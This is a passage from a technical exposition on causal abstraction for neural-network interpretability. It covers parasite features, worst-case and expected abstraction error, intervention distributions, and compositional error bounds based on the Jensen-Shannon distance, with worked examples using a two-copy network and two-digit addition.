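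The experiments rotated the activations and then applied a further linear map to just two coordinates, one of which was copied. This was enough to make gender control the verb's number in Pythia and Qwen2 models. In GPT-2 medium, a rotation alone worked about as well.

Parasite features can still work on inputs that were not used in training. One experiment made the topic of a sentence control whether Llama 3.1 8B judged the sentence positive or negative. The map was trained on topics such as "movie" and "meal", then tested on topics such as "concert" and "breakfast" with different adjectives. On the new words, copying the topic still made the intended judgement about 37 times more probable relative to the other one.

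Checking whether the altered activations look natural may not reveal a parasite feature either. Sutter and colleagues regard these features as a case of what Grant and colleagues call pernicious divergence, in which an intervention activates hidden pathways. But the steering direction may be active on many ordinary inputs, so an intervention can produce a state that the model often reaches, though never from the input in question. A penalty that keeps altered states close to natural ones could therefore leave a parasite feature in place.

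The carry in two-digit addition is a more plausible variable than gender-controlled verbs. In 27 + 64 = 91, the ones digits add up to 11, so an algorithm carries 1 to the tens. Copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into this problem should change the answer to 81. Llama 3.1 8B solves over 99% of such problems. Earlier researchers could not align it with a carry variable by rotation, but Sutter and colleagues did so with the slightly more flexible map.

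They then tested whether the model uses the two coordinates they had found. Removing them from the layer lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at 99.12% on average. This is strong but not conclusive evidence that the model doesn't use the coordinates, since other parts of the model might have compensated for their removal.

They also trained the same kind of map to make the carry change the answer by n instead of 10. Accuracy was at least 96.6% for every n from 1 to 9. No sensible method of addition has a carry that adds 7, so success with 10 is poor evidence that the model uses a carry in this form. Researchers could run this check on any alignment by testing whether the same search also fits algorithms that nobody thinks the model uses. Even if the search fits them all, the model could still have a carry variable that it encodes non-linearly.

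## Worst-case and expected distance between models

A single wrong prediction makes a high-level model inexact, so the exact definitions do not distinguish a model with one error from one that gets every prediction wrong. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) replaces this yes-or-no test with a distance between the low-level and high-level models.

Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern think that high-level models in science are generally only approximate. Their main example is a model of El Niño that Eberhardt and three other researchers had built from measurements over the equatorial Pacific. One variable summarises a grid of wind speeds, and it affects a second variable that summarises a grid of sea surface temperatures. One value of the temperature variable corresponds to what people usually call El Niño. The model predicts the effects of wind only approximately.

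### The largest gap

The distance between the models depends on a metric, a function that assigns a distance to any two high-level states. The distance is 0 if the states are identical and positive otherwise, it is the same in both directions, and going through a third state is never shorter than going directly. Beckers and colleagues let the modeller choose the metric because researchers care about different variables, but they acknowledge that the choice is crucial to how good an abstraction appears.

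A researcher who doesn't mind wrong predictions about one variable might give it a weight of 0. The resulting distance is not strictly a metric, because two different states can be at distance 0, so an error of 0 no longer shows that the models agree exactly. Interchange intervention accuracy compares only outputs, which effectively gives every intermediate variable a weight of 0. This is why an algorithm with a wrong intermediate variable could score 100% on the two-copy network.

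Suppose first that two models have the same variables and the same allowed interventions, and differ only in their equations. Their distance is the largest gap between the states they produce, over every context u and allowed intervention i:

d_max(M1, M2) = max over u and i of d(M1(u, i), M2(u, i)).

Given a low-level model M_L and a high-level model M_H, we can intervene on M_L and map the resulting state to the high level, or we can map the intervention and context to the high level, using the derived intervention map ω and a context map τ_U, and then intervene on M_H. The gap is the distance between the two resulting high-level states. For each surjective τ_U, we find the largest gap over all contexts and allowed interventions. The worst-case distance between the models is the smallest of these values.

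As a formula, with d_H for the metric on high-level states,

d_τ(M_L, M_H) = min over τ_U of max over u and i of d_H( τ(M_L(u, i)), M_H(τ_U(u), ω(i)) ).

If this distance is at most α, the high-level model is a τ-α approximate abstraction of the low-level one. If α = 0, there is no gap in any context under any allowed intervention, so the high-level model is a τ-abstraction in Beckers and Halpern's sense.

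Beckers and colleagues use the most favourable context map because they don't think this map matters much. The choice is also limited, because a single context map has to work for all the interventions. For a neural network there is often no real choice, because if the state map keeps the inputs, pairing an input with a different one already produces a mismatch.

A more common way to compare causal models is by their graphs, for example by counting the pairs of variables whose arrows differ. But Y = X and Y = 5X have the same graph, although setting X has very different effects. Another measure, the structural intervention distance, counts the pairs of variables for which setting one has a different effect on the other in the two models. It would distinguish Y = X from Y = 5X, but it would count Y = 1.01X as just as far from Y = X as Y = 5X is. It also considers only interventions on single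 variables. Beckers and colleagues object that variables sometimes act together, so distinguishing two models can require intervening on several variables at once.

An abstraction can have a small distance and still be useless. A high-level model with only one state is at distance 0 from every low-level model, because both routes always lead to that state. *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* (2023) describes a laboratory whose abstraction has an error of about 0.385 on a related measure. The one-state model has an error of 0 on that measure, but it carries no information.

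### Bounding the largest gap in a real network

Beckers and colleagues assume for simplicity that there are finitely many variables and values. In a network with real-valued units, testing a sample of interventions gives only a lower bound on the largest gap, because an untested intervention could produce a larger one.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) proves upper bounds for small vision networks. It studies circuits, which are subsets of a network's components that researchers think are responsible for some behaviour. Researchers usually test a circuit by fixing all the other components at zero or at their average values and checking whether the output stays about the same. Under the paper's stricter test, the circuit's output on each of a set of reference inputs must stay within a tolerance δ of the full network's output. This must hold for every combination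 of values that the other components take on some input from a continuous region.

The check combines the network with a copy of the circuit. The copy runs on a reference input, while the full network runs on any input from the region and supplies the values of the components the copy lacks. A verification program then tries to prove that the error stays below δ for every input in the region.

Circuits found by fixing the other components at zero or at their average values met this standard only 33% to 63% of the time, depending on the dataset and the method. When Hadad and colleagues required a proof at each step of the search, they found circuits of similar size that always met the standard. But the search took between 3 and 90 minutes on average, compared with less than a second for the usual methods, and verification programs still can't handle the largest models.

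The two-copy network shows why testing one fixed value can be misleading. Suppose the circuit leaves out H2 and we fix H2 at 0. The output is then wrong on only one of the eight inputs, (1, 1, 1). Fixing H2 at 1 instead makes the output wrong on (0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1).

### Expected gaps and the probability of a large error

The largest gap may come from a context that almost never occurs. If contexts have probabilities, we can use the expected gap over contexts instead:

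min over τ_U of max over i of Σ_u Pr(u) · d_H( τ(M_L(u, i)), M_H(τ_U(u), ω(i)) ).

The context map must also map the low-level probability distribution over contexts to the high-level one. Beckers and colleagues keep the maximum over interventions, so the distance is the expected gap under the worst intervention.

An expected gap doesn't distinguish frequent small errors from rare large ones. A model that is off by 0.1 in every context has an expected gap of 0.1, and so does a model that is off by 1 in a tenth of contexts and otherwise correct. For people who mainly want to avoid serious errors, Beckers and colleagues define d_β as the probability of a gap of at least β, again under the worst intervention. With β = 0.5, d_β is 0 for the first model and 0.1 for the second. They define d_β for models with the same variables and note that it extends to abstractions in the same way.

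The expected gap limits how likely large errors are. If the expected gap is α, the probability of a gap of at least β is at most α/β. For example, if the expected gap is 0.05, the gap is 0.5 or more in at most a tenth of contexts.

For probabilistic models, Beckers and colleagues call an abstraction exact if the two routes give the same distribution after every allowed intervention. They state that this is equivalent to an expected gap of 0. An expected gap of 0 implies that the distributions match, but the distributions can also match when the expected gap is not 0.

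A counterexample is the alarm that a fair coin sets to ring either when there is a disaster or when there isn't, since a model with no link between disasters and the alarm still gives the right distributions. Suppose the two interventions are causing a disaster and preventing one. However the coin lands, the real alarm rings after one intervention and stays silent after the other. In the model without the link, the alarm does the same thing after both, so the model is wrong about at least one intervention in every context. If any mismatch counts as 1, the model's expected gap is at least 0.5 for one of the interventions.

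The expected gap is stricter than a comparison of distributions because it compares the models context by context. This is an advantage for neural networks, where researchers can run the same input with and without an intervention. In most other sciences, researchers cannot observe the same context twice, so they may only be able to compare distributions.

### Different ways to carry out one intervention

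Both the largest gap and the expected gap depend on the worst low-level intervention, even if nobody would ever perform it. Beckers and colleagues give the example of setting a room's temperature to 70°F. We could heat the room evenly, or we could superheat one corner and freeze the rest so that the average is 70°F. A model that predicts how comfortable people are at 70°F would be badly wrong about the room with the superheated corner, but that error hardly matters if every heater has a fan that circulates the air.

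They represent such knowledge with an intervention distribution. For each high-level intervention j, it gives the probability Pr(i | j) that the low-level intervention i is the one that carries it out. Every allowed low-level intervention that maps to j must have a positive probability, and all others have probability 0. The error is then

min over τ_U of max over j of Σ_u Pr(u) Σ_i Pr(i | j) · d_H( τ(M_L(u, i)), M_H(τ_U(u), ω(i)) ).

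The maximum is now over high-level interventions. For each of them, we average over contexts and over the ways of carrying it out. (Some later authors average over the high-level interventions as well. Dyer, Bishop and colleagues (2023), in *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Agent-based Simulators*, do so because policymakers care about some interventions more than others.)

### Three errors for the two-copy network

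We can calculate all of these errors for the two-copy network. Suppose we always set both hidden units and allow all four combinations of 0 and 1. We read S from H1, treat the eight inputs as equally likely, and count any mismatch between two high-level states as a distance of 1. Setting the pair to (1, 0) or (1, 1) then counts as S ← 1, and (0, 0) or (0, 1) as S ← 0.

| H1, H2 set to | Counts as | Gap when C = 0 | Gap when C = 1 | Expected gap |
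|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | S ← 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | S ← 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1, 0 | S ← 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1, 1 | S ← 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The largest gap is 1, because the algorithm's output is wrong whenever the hidden units differ and C = 1. The expected gap under the worst intervention is 0.5, because C = 1 on half of the inputs. If the mixed states make up 10% of the realisations of each value of S, the error for S ← 0 is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, and the error for S ← 1 is the same. Changing the context map can't reduce any of these numbers, because pairing an input with a different one produces a mismatch under all four settings.

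So the same network and algorithm have an error of 1, 0.5 or 0.05, depending on the measure. If we remove the mixed states from the allowed set, the error is 0.

More generally, if the mixed states make up a share p of the realisations, the error is p/2. The definition requires p to be positive as long as the mixed states are allowed, but we can make p as small as we like. An error of 0.05 could therefore come from an algorithm that is wrong in 5% of contexts however we carry out the intervention, or from one that is wrong in half of all contexts under an intervention with a weight of 10%. To tell these cases apart, we need the error for each low-level intervention, as in the table.

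A small error also doesn't show which unit carries S. If we read S off H2 instead, the mixed states cause errors when C = 0 rather than when C = 1, and the three errors are again 1, 0.5 and 0.05. The errors are also the same if we read S as H1 AND H2 or as H1 OR H2, though mixed states then make up 10% of the realisations of whichever value of S they count as. An error of 0.05 is therefore equally good evidence that H1 carries S and that H2 does.

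### Where the weights come from

People often make causal claims about an aggregate without saying how anyone would change that aggregate. Tsao, Muandet and colleagues (2026) argue in *Lost in Aggregation* that every such claim presupposes a distribution over the ways of carrying out the intervention. A claim that more education raises income, for example, treats all kinds of education as one quantity, although a year of one kind may raise income more than a year of another.

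The formula for linear models also covers total cholesterol, whose effect on the heart disease score 2·LDL − HDL depends on the diet. If a share s of each extra unit of total cholesterol is LDL and the rest is HDL, that unit changes the score by 2s − (1 − s) = 3s − 1. Without a value for s, the effect of total cholesterol on the score is undetermined.

We might weight each realisation by how often it occurs when nobody intervenes. Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, do this in an example with three insurance plans. Two are cheap, and one of these gets 90% of claims approved while the other gets 10%. One company sells the better cheap plan four times as often as the worse one, and a second company does the reverse. If "choose a cheap plan" means choosing between the cheap plans in the company's usual proportions, the chance of approval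 is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 at the first company and 0.26 at the second.

Here the weights depend on the context, whereas in Beckers and colleagues' definition they are fixed. Xia and Bareinboim also treat the difference between the cheap plans as randomness in the high-level model rather than as an error, and prove that the resulting model answers every high-level causal question correctly for the chosen weights. In this model the company affects approval even when we fix the type of plan, although in the detailed model it affects approval only through the plan it sells. A high-level model can therefore have no error by this standard and still poorly predict the effect of either cheap plan.

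In the two-copy network, weighting states by their natural frequencies would give the mixed states a weight of 0, because H1 and H2 never differ when the network runs undisturbed. This weighting is reasonable for studying how the network computes its answers on ordinary inputs, but poor for studying what each unit contributes, because only the mixed states distinguish the effects of the two units.

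Tsao and colleagues also warn against treating an intervention as waiting for the aggregate to reach the desired value by itself. The components would still depend on their usual causes, and if those causes also affected the outcome, we would mistake their influence for an effect of the aggregate. Some values may also never occur naturally, and people often want causal models precisely to predict what would happen at those values. Overwriting a network's units cuts them off from the input, which avoids the problem of shared causes, but we still have to decide how to weight values that no input produces.

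Deriving the weights from something else still leaves the modeller with a choice. For example, *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions* (2024) uses Bayes' rule to calculate them from a prior distribution over low-level interventions, which the modeller has to choose.

### Splitting the error into two steps

Beckers and colleagues also ask whether we can understand an approximate abstraction as an approximation combined with an exact abstraction. In the ideal gas law, for example, we first assume that molecules collide without friction, which is only approximately true, and then replace their kinetic energy with temperature, which is an abstraction.

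If we first abstract a network exactly and then approximate the result, the error stays the same. Suppose a high-level model is an exact abstraction of a network, and we replace it with a simpler model whose predictions are always within α of the exact model's. The simpler model is then a τ-α approximate abstraction of the network, because the exact model always gives the state we get by applying τ to the network.

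If the approximation comes first, the error can grow or shrink. Suppose we replace a network with a simplified one that is always within α of it, and a high-level model is an exact abstraction of the simplified network. The high-level model is then within kα of the original network, where k is the largest value, over contexts and allowed interventions, of

(distance between the two networks' states after applying τ) / (distance between the states before applying τ).

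The factor k is needed because the two distances use different metrics. For example, suppose a high-level variable is 1 if a unit's activation is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. If the activation is 0.51 in the original network and 0.49 in the simplified one, a low-level distance of 0.02 becomes a high-level distance of 1, so k is at least 50. If instead the only high-level variable is the average of 100 units, and the low-level distance is the sum of the differences in those units, k is at most 1/100. Closely approximating a network's activations therefore does not guarantee a close high-level description, especially if the state map has sharp thresholds.

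These results give the total error once the two steps are known. In practice, researchers usually already have an approximate abstraction and want to know where its error comes from. They could look for a nearby network that the algorithm describes exactly, or a nearby algorithm that describes the network exactly.

For constructive state maps, which compute each high-level variable from its own group of units, Beckers and colleagues prove that we can always make the high-level model an exact abstraction by changing only the low-level equations, keeping the low-level variables and allowed interventions. The proof constructs the new equations by running the high-level model and translating each of its states into some low-level state that τ maps to it. The unmapped variables take arbitrary constant values and affect nothing else. The altered model need not be close to the original, since it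 is basically the high-level model written in low-level variables, and the proof never uses the size of α.

In the two-copy network, with S read off H1 and H2 unmapped, this construction fixes H2 at a constant such as 0. The altered network differs from the original even without an intervention, since H2 is 1 in the original on input (1, 1, 0). A milder repair keeps the equation for H2 and changes only the output, to Y = H1 XOR C. This network behaves like the original on all eight inputs, and the algorithm describes it exactly even in the mixed states. But H2 no longer affects the output, whereas in the original it determines the output when C = 1. So the algorithm's exact fit to the repaired network is not evidence that the original network's output depends only on H1 and C.

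The guarantee fails if high-level variables share low-level ones. Beckers and colleagues give an example with three binary variables, A, B and C. One high-level variable records whether A and B differ, and another records whether B and C differ. The high-level model predicts that neither pair ever differs, even when we set A or B. In an exact low-level model, B would have to take A's value whenever we set A, and A would have to take B's value whenever we set B. The definition does not allow this circular dependence.

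We also cannot always repair the high-level model, even if the state map is constructive. In another of their examples, X2 copies X1, and X3 copies X2. The high-level model has two variables, the pair (X1, X3) and X2. Setting the pair to (1, 0) makes X2 equal to 1, and setting it to (0, 1) makes X2 equal to 0, so X2 has to depend on the pair. But when X1 is 0, setting X2 to 0 makes the pair (0, 0), and setting X2 to 1 makes it (0, 1), so the pair also has to depend on X2. No acyclic set of equations can reproduce both effects.

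This example violates the rule, which Xia and Bareinboim adopt, that no causal path may leave a group and come back to it. Following the rule does not guarantee a repair, however. The two-copy network follows it, but when C = 1, the network's output differs between (1, 1) and (1, 0), although both count as S ← 1. Any algorithm with these variables must give the same output in both cases, so its largest gap is 1 whatever its equations are. The error comes from the choice of variables, and only a finer variable, such as the four-valued one, can remove it.

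## Error measures that stay bounded when abstractions are chained

Researchers often simplify a model in stages, for example by pruning a network and then describing the pruned network with an algorithm. A chain of exact transformations is exact, but if the stages are approximate, we need to know how large the error of the whole chain can be. Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, argue that a measure of abstraction error should be compositional, meaning that the errors of the stages bound the error of the whole chain. Otherwise researchers would have to compare every new simplification with the original model, even if they had carefully tested the previous one.

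### Two small errors and one large one

Their example is a room with two air conditioners, A1 and A2, whose settings are independent and uniformly distributed over the whole numbers from 1 to 100. The temperature T also runs from 1 to 100. If both are at 100, the probability that T = n is proportional to 1/n². If A1 is at 100 and A2 is not, the probability is proportional to 1/n³. If A1 is not at 100, the probability is proportional to 1/100ⁿ, which makes a temperature of 1 almost certain.

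Call this model M. A simpler model, M′, removes the influence of A2 on the temperature, and a third, M″, removes the influence of A1 as well. Each air conditioner is at 100 only 1% of the time, so M′ mostly reflects what happens when A2 is at some other setting, and M″ mostly reflects what happens when A1 is. The models make these predictions when we set both air conditioners to 100:

| Model | What affects T | Probability that T is above 1 | Probability that T = 3 |
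|---|---|---|---|
| M | A1 and A2 | 39% | 6.8% |
| M′ | A1 | 17% | 3.1% |
| M″ | neither | 1% | 0.04% |

A standard way to compare two such predictions is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For a reference distribution p and an approximation q, it is

KL(p, q) = Σ p(x) · ln( p(x) / q(x) ).

The divergence is 0.22 between M and M′ and 0.39 between M′ and M″, both of which Rischel and Weichwald call fairly small. But between M and M″ it is 1.52, more than twice the sum of the other two.

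This happens because the KL divergence averages the log ratio of the two models' probabilities, weighted by the reference model's probabilities. M″ greatly underestimates the probability of higher temperatures. When M′ is the reference, these temperatures have little weight, so the average is only 0.39. M gives them more than twice as much weight, and averaging the same log ratios of M′ to M″ with M's probabilities gives about 1.30. Adding the 0.22 from the first step gives 1.52.

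The discrepancy can be arbitrarily large. For three distributions over the positive integers with probabilities proportional to 1/n², 1/n³ and 1/2ⁿ, the divergence is finite between the first and second and between the second and third, but infinite between the first and third. By mixing these distributions and truncating them at a large n, Rischel and Weichwald make the divergence at each step as small as they like while the combined divergence exceeds any number they choose. Bounding the divergence at each step therefore does not bound it for the whole chain.

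### Kernels and model transformations

Their solution uses a little category theory. A category consists of objects and arrows between them. An arrow from X to Y and an arrow from Y to Z combine into an arrow from X to Z. When we combine three arrows in a row, it doesn't matter which two we combine first. Every object also has an arrow to itself that leaves any arrow it combines with unchanged.

One category they use has finite sets as its objects and kernels as its arrows. A kernel is a table in which each row gives the probability of every output for one input. To combine two kernels, we draw an output from the first and use it as the input to the second. An ordinary function is a kernel in which every row has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere.

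In the other category, the objects are causal models and the arrows are transformations between them. Each model has finitely many variables with finitely many values and no circular dependence, and each variable has a kernel that gives the probabilities of its values for every combination of its direct causes. A transformation from a low-level model to a high-level one has three parts:

- The variable map assigns every low-level variable to a high-level variable, and every high-level variable receives at least one.
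- For each high-level variable, a measurement function computes its value from the values of its group of low-level variables.
- For each high-level variable, an intervention kernel gives the probability of each way of setting its group when we set the variable to a given value.

The measurement functions map the low level to the high level and together serve as a state map. The intervention kernels map the high level to the low level and serve as an intervention distribution, such as the mix of diets that people prescribe to reach a given total cholesterol.

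The variable map covers every low-level variable. Zennaro describes this kind of requirement as treating abstraction as a strict coarsening, which may merge low-level variables but can't omit any. Rischel's earlier thesis let the modeller select the relevant variables and drop the rest.

### The error and why it adds up

Rischel and Weichwald replace the KL divergence with the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Suppose a fair coin decides whether we draw an outcome from distribution p or from distribution q. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the average amount of information, in bits, that the outcome gives about the coin. If m is the average of p and q, the divergence is

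JSD(p, q) = ½ Σ p(x) · log₂( p(x) / m(x) ) + ½ Σ q(x) · log₂( q(x) / m(x) ).

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no outcome is possible under both. It can't exceed 1, because m gives every outcome at least half the probability that either p or q gives it, so neither p/m nor q/m can be greater than 2.

The Jensen-Shannon distance is the square root of this divergence. Without the square root, two steps through an intermediate distribution could still add up to less than the direct step. For example, the divergence is 0.31 between a coin that always lands heads and a fair coin, and also 0.31 between a fair coin and one that always lands tails, but it is 1 between the two biased coins. The corresponding distances are 0.56, 0.56 and 1, so the two steps add up to more than the direct distance.

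To find the error of a transformation, we set some high-level variables to chosen values and compare two distributions over high-level states. The first comes from the high-level model under this intervention. For the second, we use the intervention kernels to select a low-level intervention, run the low-level model under it, and convert the result into a high-level state with the measurement functions. The error is the largest Jensen-Shannon distance between the two distributions, over all sets of high-level variables and all values.

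For the air conditioners, the errors are 0.2 for the first step and 0.22 for the second. The error for both steps together is 0.37, which is within the bound of 0.2 + 0.22 = 0.42. (These figures use natural logarithms. With base 2, as in the formula above, they are about 0.24, 0.26 and 0.45.)

To see why such a bound always holds, consider a chain from M to M′ to M″ and some intervention on M″. There are three ways to predict the result:

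1. Run M″ itself.
2. Go down to M′, run it, and measure the result in the terms of M″.
3. Go down through M′ to M, run M, and measure the result in the terms of M′ and then of M″.

The distance between the first two predictions is at most the error of the second transformation. The last two predictions start with the same random choice of an intervention on M′ and end with the same measurement. They differ only in between, where one runs M′ and the other maps the intervention to M, runs M and maps the result back to M′. For any particular intervention on M′, the distance between the results of these two procedures is at most the error of the first transformation.

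The shared start and end can't make the difference larger. Applying the same measurement to an outcome can only discard information about which model produced it. Choosing the intervention at random makes the models no easier to tell apart than using the intervention that separates them most, even for someone who knows which intervention was chosen. So the distance between the second and third predictions is at most the first error, and the distance between the first and third is at most the sum of the two errors.

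The sum is only an upper bound. If M and M″ make the same predictions and M′ makes different ones, both steps have an error but the chain has none. In long chains, the bound also becomes useless once the errors of the steps add up to 1 or more, because no distance can exceed 1.

### The two-copy network

Suppose we assign both hidden units of the two-copy network to S, read S off H1, and let mixed states make up 10% of the realisations. The intervention kernel for S is then:

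| S set to | H1, H2 = 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The algorithm's error is largest when we set C to 1 as well. If S is 0, the algorithm always outputs 1. The network outputs 1 − H2, so it outputs 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1. The average of the two distributions gives these outputs probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, and the divergence is

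½ · log₂(1/0.95) + ½ · ( 0.9 · log₂(0.9/0.95) + 0.1 · log₂(0.1/0.05) ) ≈ 0.052.

The error is the square root, about 0.23. The same calculation for other shares gives:

| Share of mixed states | Error |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 1% | 0.07 |
| 10% | 0.23 |
| 50% | 0.56 |
| 100% | 1 |

With the same 10% share, the expected gap was only 0.05 because it averages over inputs, and the mixed states cause no error when C = 0. Here C is a variable of the high-level model, so the maximum includes interventions that hold it at 1. The square root also enlarges small errors. For a small share p, the error is close to √(p/2), so making mixed states a hundred times rarer reduces the error only tenfold.

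Like the expected gap, this error depends on the weight we give the mixed states. If the kernel assigned a single setting to each value of S, the largest distance would be either 0 or 1, because the network and the algorithm are both deterministic once we set the inputs.

We can also split this abstraction into a chain of two stages. The first replaces H1 and H2 with the four-valued variable and is exact. The second merges the four values into the two values of S and has an error of 0.23. The bound on the chain's error is 0 + 0.23 = 0.23, which is also its actual error.

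Requiring every unit to belong to a variable exposes a problem that an alignment with unmapped units can hide. The earlier algorithm outputs S when C = 0 and 1 − (A AND B) when C = 1. Its alignment reads S off H1 and leaves out H2. To fit the definition, we could give H2 its own high-level variable, W, that has only one value and affects nothing. But then we must also consider setting W, which means setting H2 to 0 or 1 with probabilities we choose. When C = 1, the algorithm outputs 1 if A = B = 0 and 0 if A = B = 1, but the network outputs 1 − H2 in both cases. Whatever probabilities we choose, the network is wrong at least half the time for one of these inputs, so the error is at least 0.56.

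However, intervention kernels can't represent every experiment on a network, because they set a whole group at once, with probabilities that depend only on the value of the high-level variable. When researchers copy H1 alone from another input, H2 keeps its value from the base, so the state of the pair also depends on A and B.

### Is it better to avoid choosing a metric?

Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern let the modeller choose a metric for how far apart two high-level states are. Rischel and Weichwald object that the modeller can define this metric only after choosing the high-level variables, and so has to decide how important these variables are before knowing whether they are any good. This is awkward when one is still searching for an abstraction. They also object that a sensible metric requires detailed knowledge of what the model is for, and a modeller with that knowledge can test how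 well the model's recommendations work for the task without comparing it to a more detailed model. When the task is unknown, the modeller needs a measure of general resemblance, and the Jensen-Shannon distance provides one without a metric on outcomes.

But some errors matter more than others, and the Jensen-Shannon distance ignores how far apart two outcomes are. If a network always outputs 81 and the algorithm predicts 82, the distance is 1, the same as if the algorithm had predicted 5,000. This is a serious drawback for activations and other numerical quantities, which an algorithm will rarely predict exactly. The modeller can sort the values into coarser bands, but choosing the bands is another way of deciding which errors matter. A researcher may also know something about which errors matter without knowing the exact task, for example that rounding errors are harmless.

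Rischel and Weichwald note that one could replace the Jensen-Shannon distance with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one has to move probability, on average, to turn one distribution into another. Errors then add up as long as no map between the models increases the distance between two points. Otherwise, a map could send two points at a distance of 1 to points at a distance of 2, which would double the error from the earlier stage. State maps with sharp thresholds can violate this condition. The Jensen-Shannon distance doesn't require it, but treats all mismatches alike.

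### The recognition game

Both models in a comparison may be wrong about the world, and the simpler one may even be closer to the truth. Rischel and Weichwald therefore relate their error to a game that experimenters could play:

1. Player A chooses an intervention and tells player B what it is.
2. A tosses a fair coin. Depending on the result, A either carries out the intervention in reality and measures the variables, or draws their values from the model's prediction.
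3. B sees the values but not the coin, and states a probability p that they came from reality.
4. B scores 1 + log₂ p if they did, and 1 + log₂(1 − p) if they did not.

B can guarantee a score of 0 by always answering ½. A certain answer earns 1 point if it is right and an infinite penalty if it is wrong, so B does best by stating the true probability given the values. B's expected score is then the Jensen-Shannon divergence between reality and the model, which is the square of the distance.

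Suppose the two-copy network serves as reality, with S set to 0, C set to 1 and mixed states at 10%. In 5% of rounds, B sees an output of 0, which must have come from the network, and scores 1. If B sees an output of 1, the probability that the network produced it is 0.45/0.95, or about 47%. B states this probability and scores about −0.08 if the network produced the output and 0.07 if the algorithm did. The expected score is 0.05 × 1 − 0.45 × 0.078 + 0.5 × 0.074, or about 0.052, which equals the divergence given earlier.

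The game also lets researchers carry over what they learn about one model to a simplified version of it. Write e(M) for the best expected score against model M under the intervention that suits B most. If a transformation from M to M′ has error ε, then

√e(M′) ≤ √e(M) + ε.

For example, if experiments show that e(M) is 0.01 and the transformation has an error of 0.2, then √e(M′) is at most 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, so e(M′) is at most 0.09. This bound requires no new experiments, provided that experimenters intervene on M′ as the kernel describes and measure its variables by applying the measurement functions to those of M.

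An interpretability researcher could play the game with a program as player B, since the network can be run. A program that plays imperfectly has a lower expected score than the best player, so its average score over many rounds estimates a lower bound on the divergence. A low score could mean either that the algorithm is accurate or that the program is bad at telling the algorithm from the network.

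### Errors that do not combine within a model

*Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* generalises this kind of error to four measures, which differ in the level where the comparison starts and ends. To go down, all of them spread a high-level value evenly over the low-level values that map to it, an assumption that may be physically meaningless. For the two-copy network with S read off H1, the four measures give:

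| Measure | Starts at | Ends at | Routes compared | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional consistency | low | high | up and across; across and up | 1 |
| Interventional information loss | low | low | across; up, across and down | 1 |
| Superresolution information loss | high | high | across; down, across and up | 0.56 |
| Superresolution consistency | high | low | across and down; down and across | 0.56 |

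The first two measures start from particular low-level interventions, so a single mixed state is enough to give the maximum error. The third measure is equivalent to an intervention kernel with 50% mixed states.

The best error measure depends on how the abstraction will be used. In a simulated health study, a simple model predicted how smoking affects a health index. With smoking set to 0, the abstraction with the best interventional consistency gave one value of the index a probability of 0.600, compared with 0.607 in the detailed model. But when the simple model replaced part of the detailed one to predict car accidents, this abstraction gave accidents a probability of 0.26 instead of 0.68. The abstraction with the least information loss gave 0.43, which is closer but still too low.

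The paper proves that all four measures satisfy the additive bound for chains of abstractions. For the three that go down, the bound holds only if we go down the chain one stage at a time. Suppose an input has three values and the output is 1 only for the third. The first abstraction merges the first two values, and the second merges everything that remains. If we spread the final value evenly over the two intermediate ones, the output is 1 half the time, and both stages can have a superresolution information loss of 0. But if we spread it evenly over the three original values, the output is 1 only a third of the time, and the chain has an error of 0.14. Rischel and Weichwald avoid this problem because the kernel for a chain is always the combination of the kernels for its stages.

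All four measures fail, however, when errors are combined within a single model. Suppose that in the low-level model X is a fair random bit, Y copies X, and Z is X XOR Y. The high-level model is the chain X → Y → Z, in which Y copies X and Z is a fair coin toss whatever Y is. Setting X has the same effect on Y in both models. Setting Y makes Z a fair coin toss in both models, because X still varies in the low-level one. Each link therefore has an error of 0. But when we set X, Z is always 0 in the low-level model and random in the high-level one, which gives an error of 0.56.

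Joint interventions can fail in the same way. Suppose W1 and W2 both copy a hidden random bit, and Y is W1 XOR W2. Setting either one alone makes Y a fair coin toss, but setting both determines Y. A high-level model in which Y is always a coin toss is therefore correct for each single intervention but wrong for the joint one.

A researcher therefore can't establish an algorithm by checking its arrows or variables one at a time. The maximum in Rischel and Weichwald's error covers joint interventions and compares all the variables at once, so it would reveal both failures. But each additional high-level variable doubles the number of sets to check.

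### Abstraction as a natural transformation

Lorenz and Tull use category theory to compare kinds of exact abstraction. They treat a causal model as assigning a kernel to each query in a set. For example, a query might be how the output depends on the inputs and on the value we set S to. An abstraction pairs each high-level query with a low-level one and supplies a state map for each variable. Applying the low-level kernel and then the state maps must give the same result as applying the state maps and then the high-level kernel. Category theorists call a family of maps with this property a natural transformation.

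Constructive abstraction and interchange abstraction both have this form and differ only in which values their queries may set. A single argument shows that chaining abstractions of either kind gives another of the same kind. The argument covers only perfect matches, and Lorenz and Tull leave approximate versions to future work. Their result doesn't establish what imperfect interchange scores at two stages imply about the whole chain.

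Lorenz and Tull prove that, for deterministic models such as neural networks, one can check from the connections alone whether a constructive abstraction is also mechanism-level, meaning that an identifiable piece of the network corresponds to each high-level equation. The test traces the connections backwards from each high-level variable's group of units, stopping wherever they reach the group of one of that variable's direct causes. The abstraction is mechanism-level if no trace reaches a unit in any other variable's group. An abstraction fails the test, for example, when one variable's units feed into another variable's group although the high-level algorithm has no corresponding arrow. It can still be a constructive abstraction if the state map ignores the effect. The election with 99 voters passes the test, and Lorenz and Tull ask whether every good constructive abstraction should.

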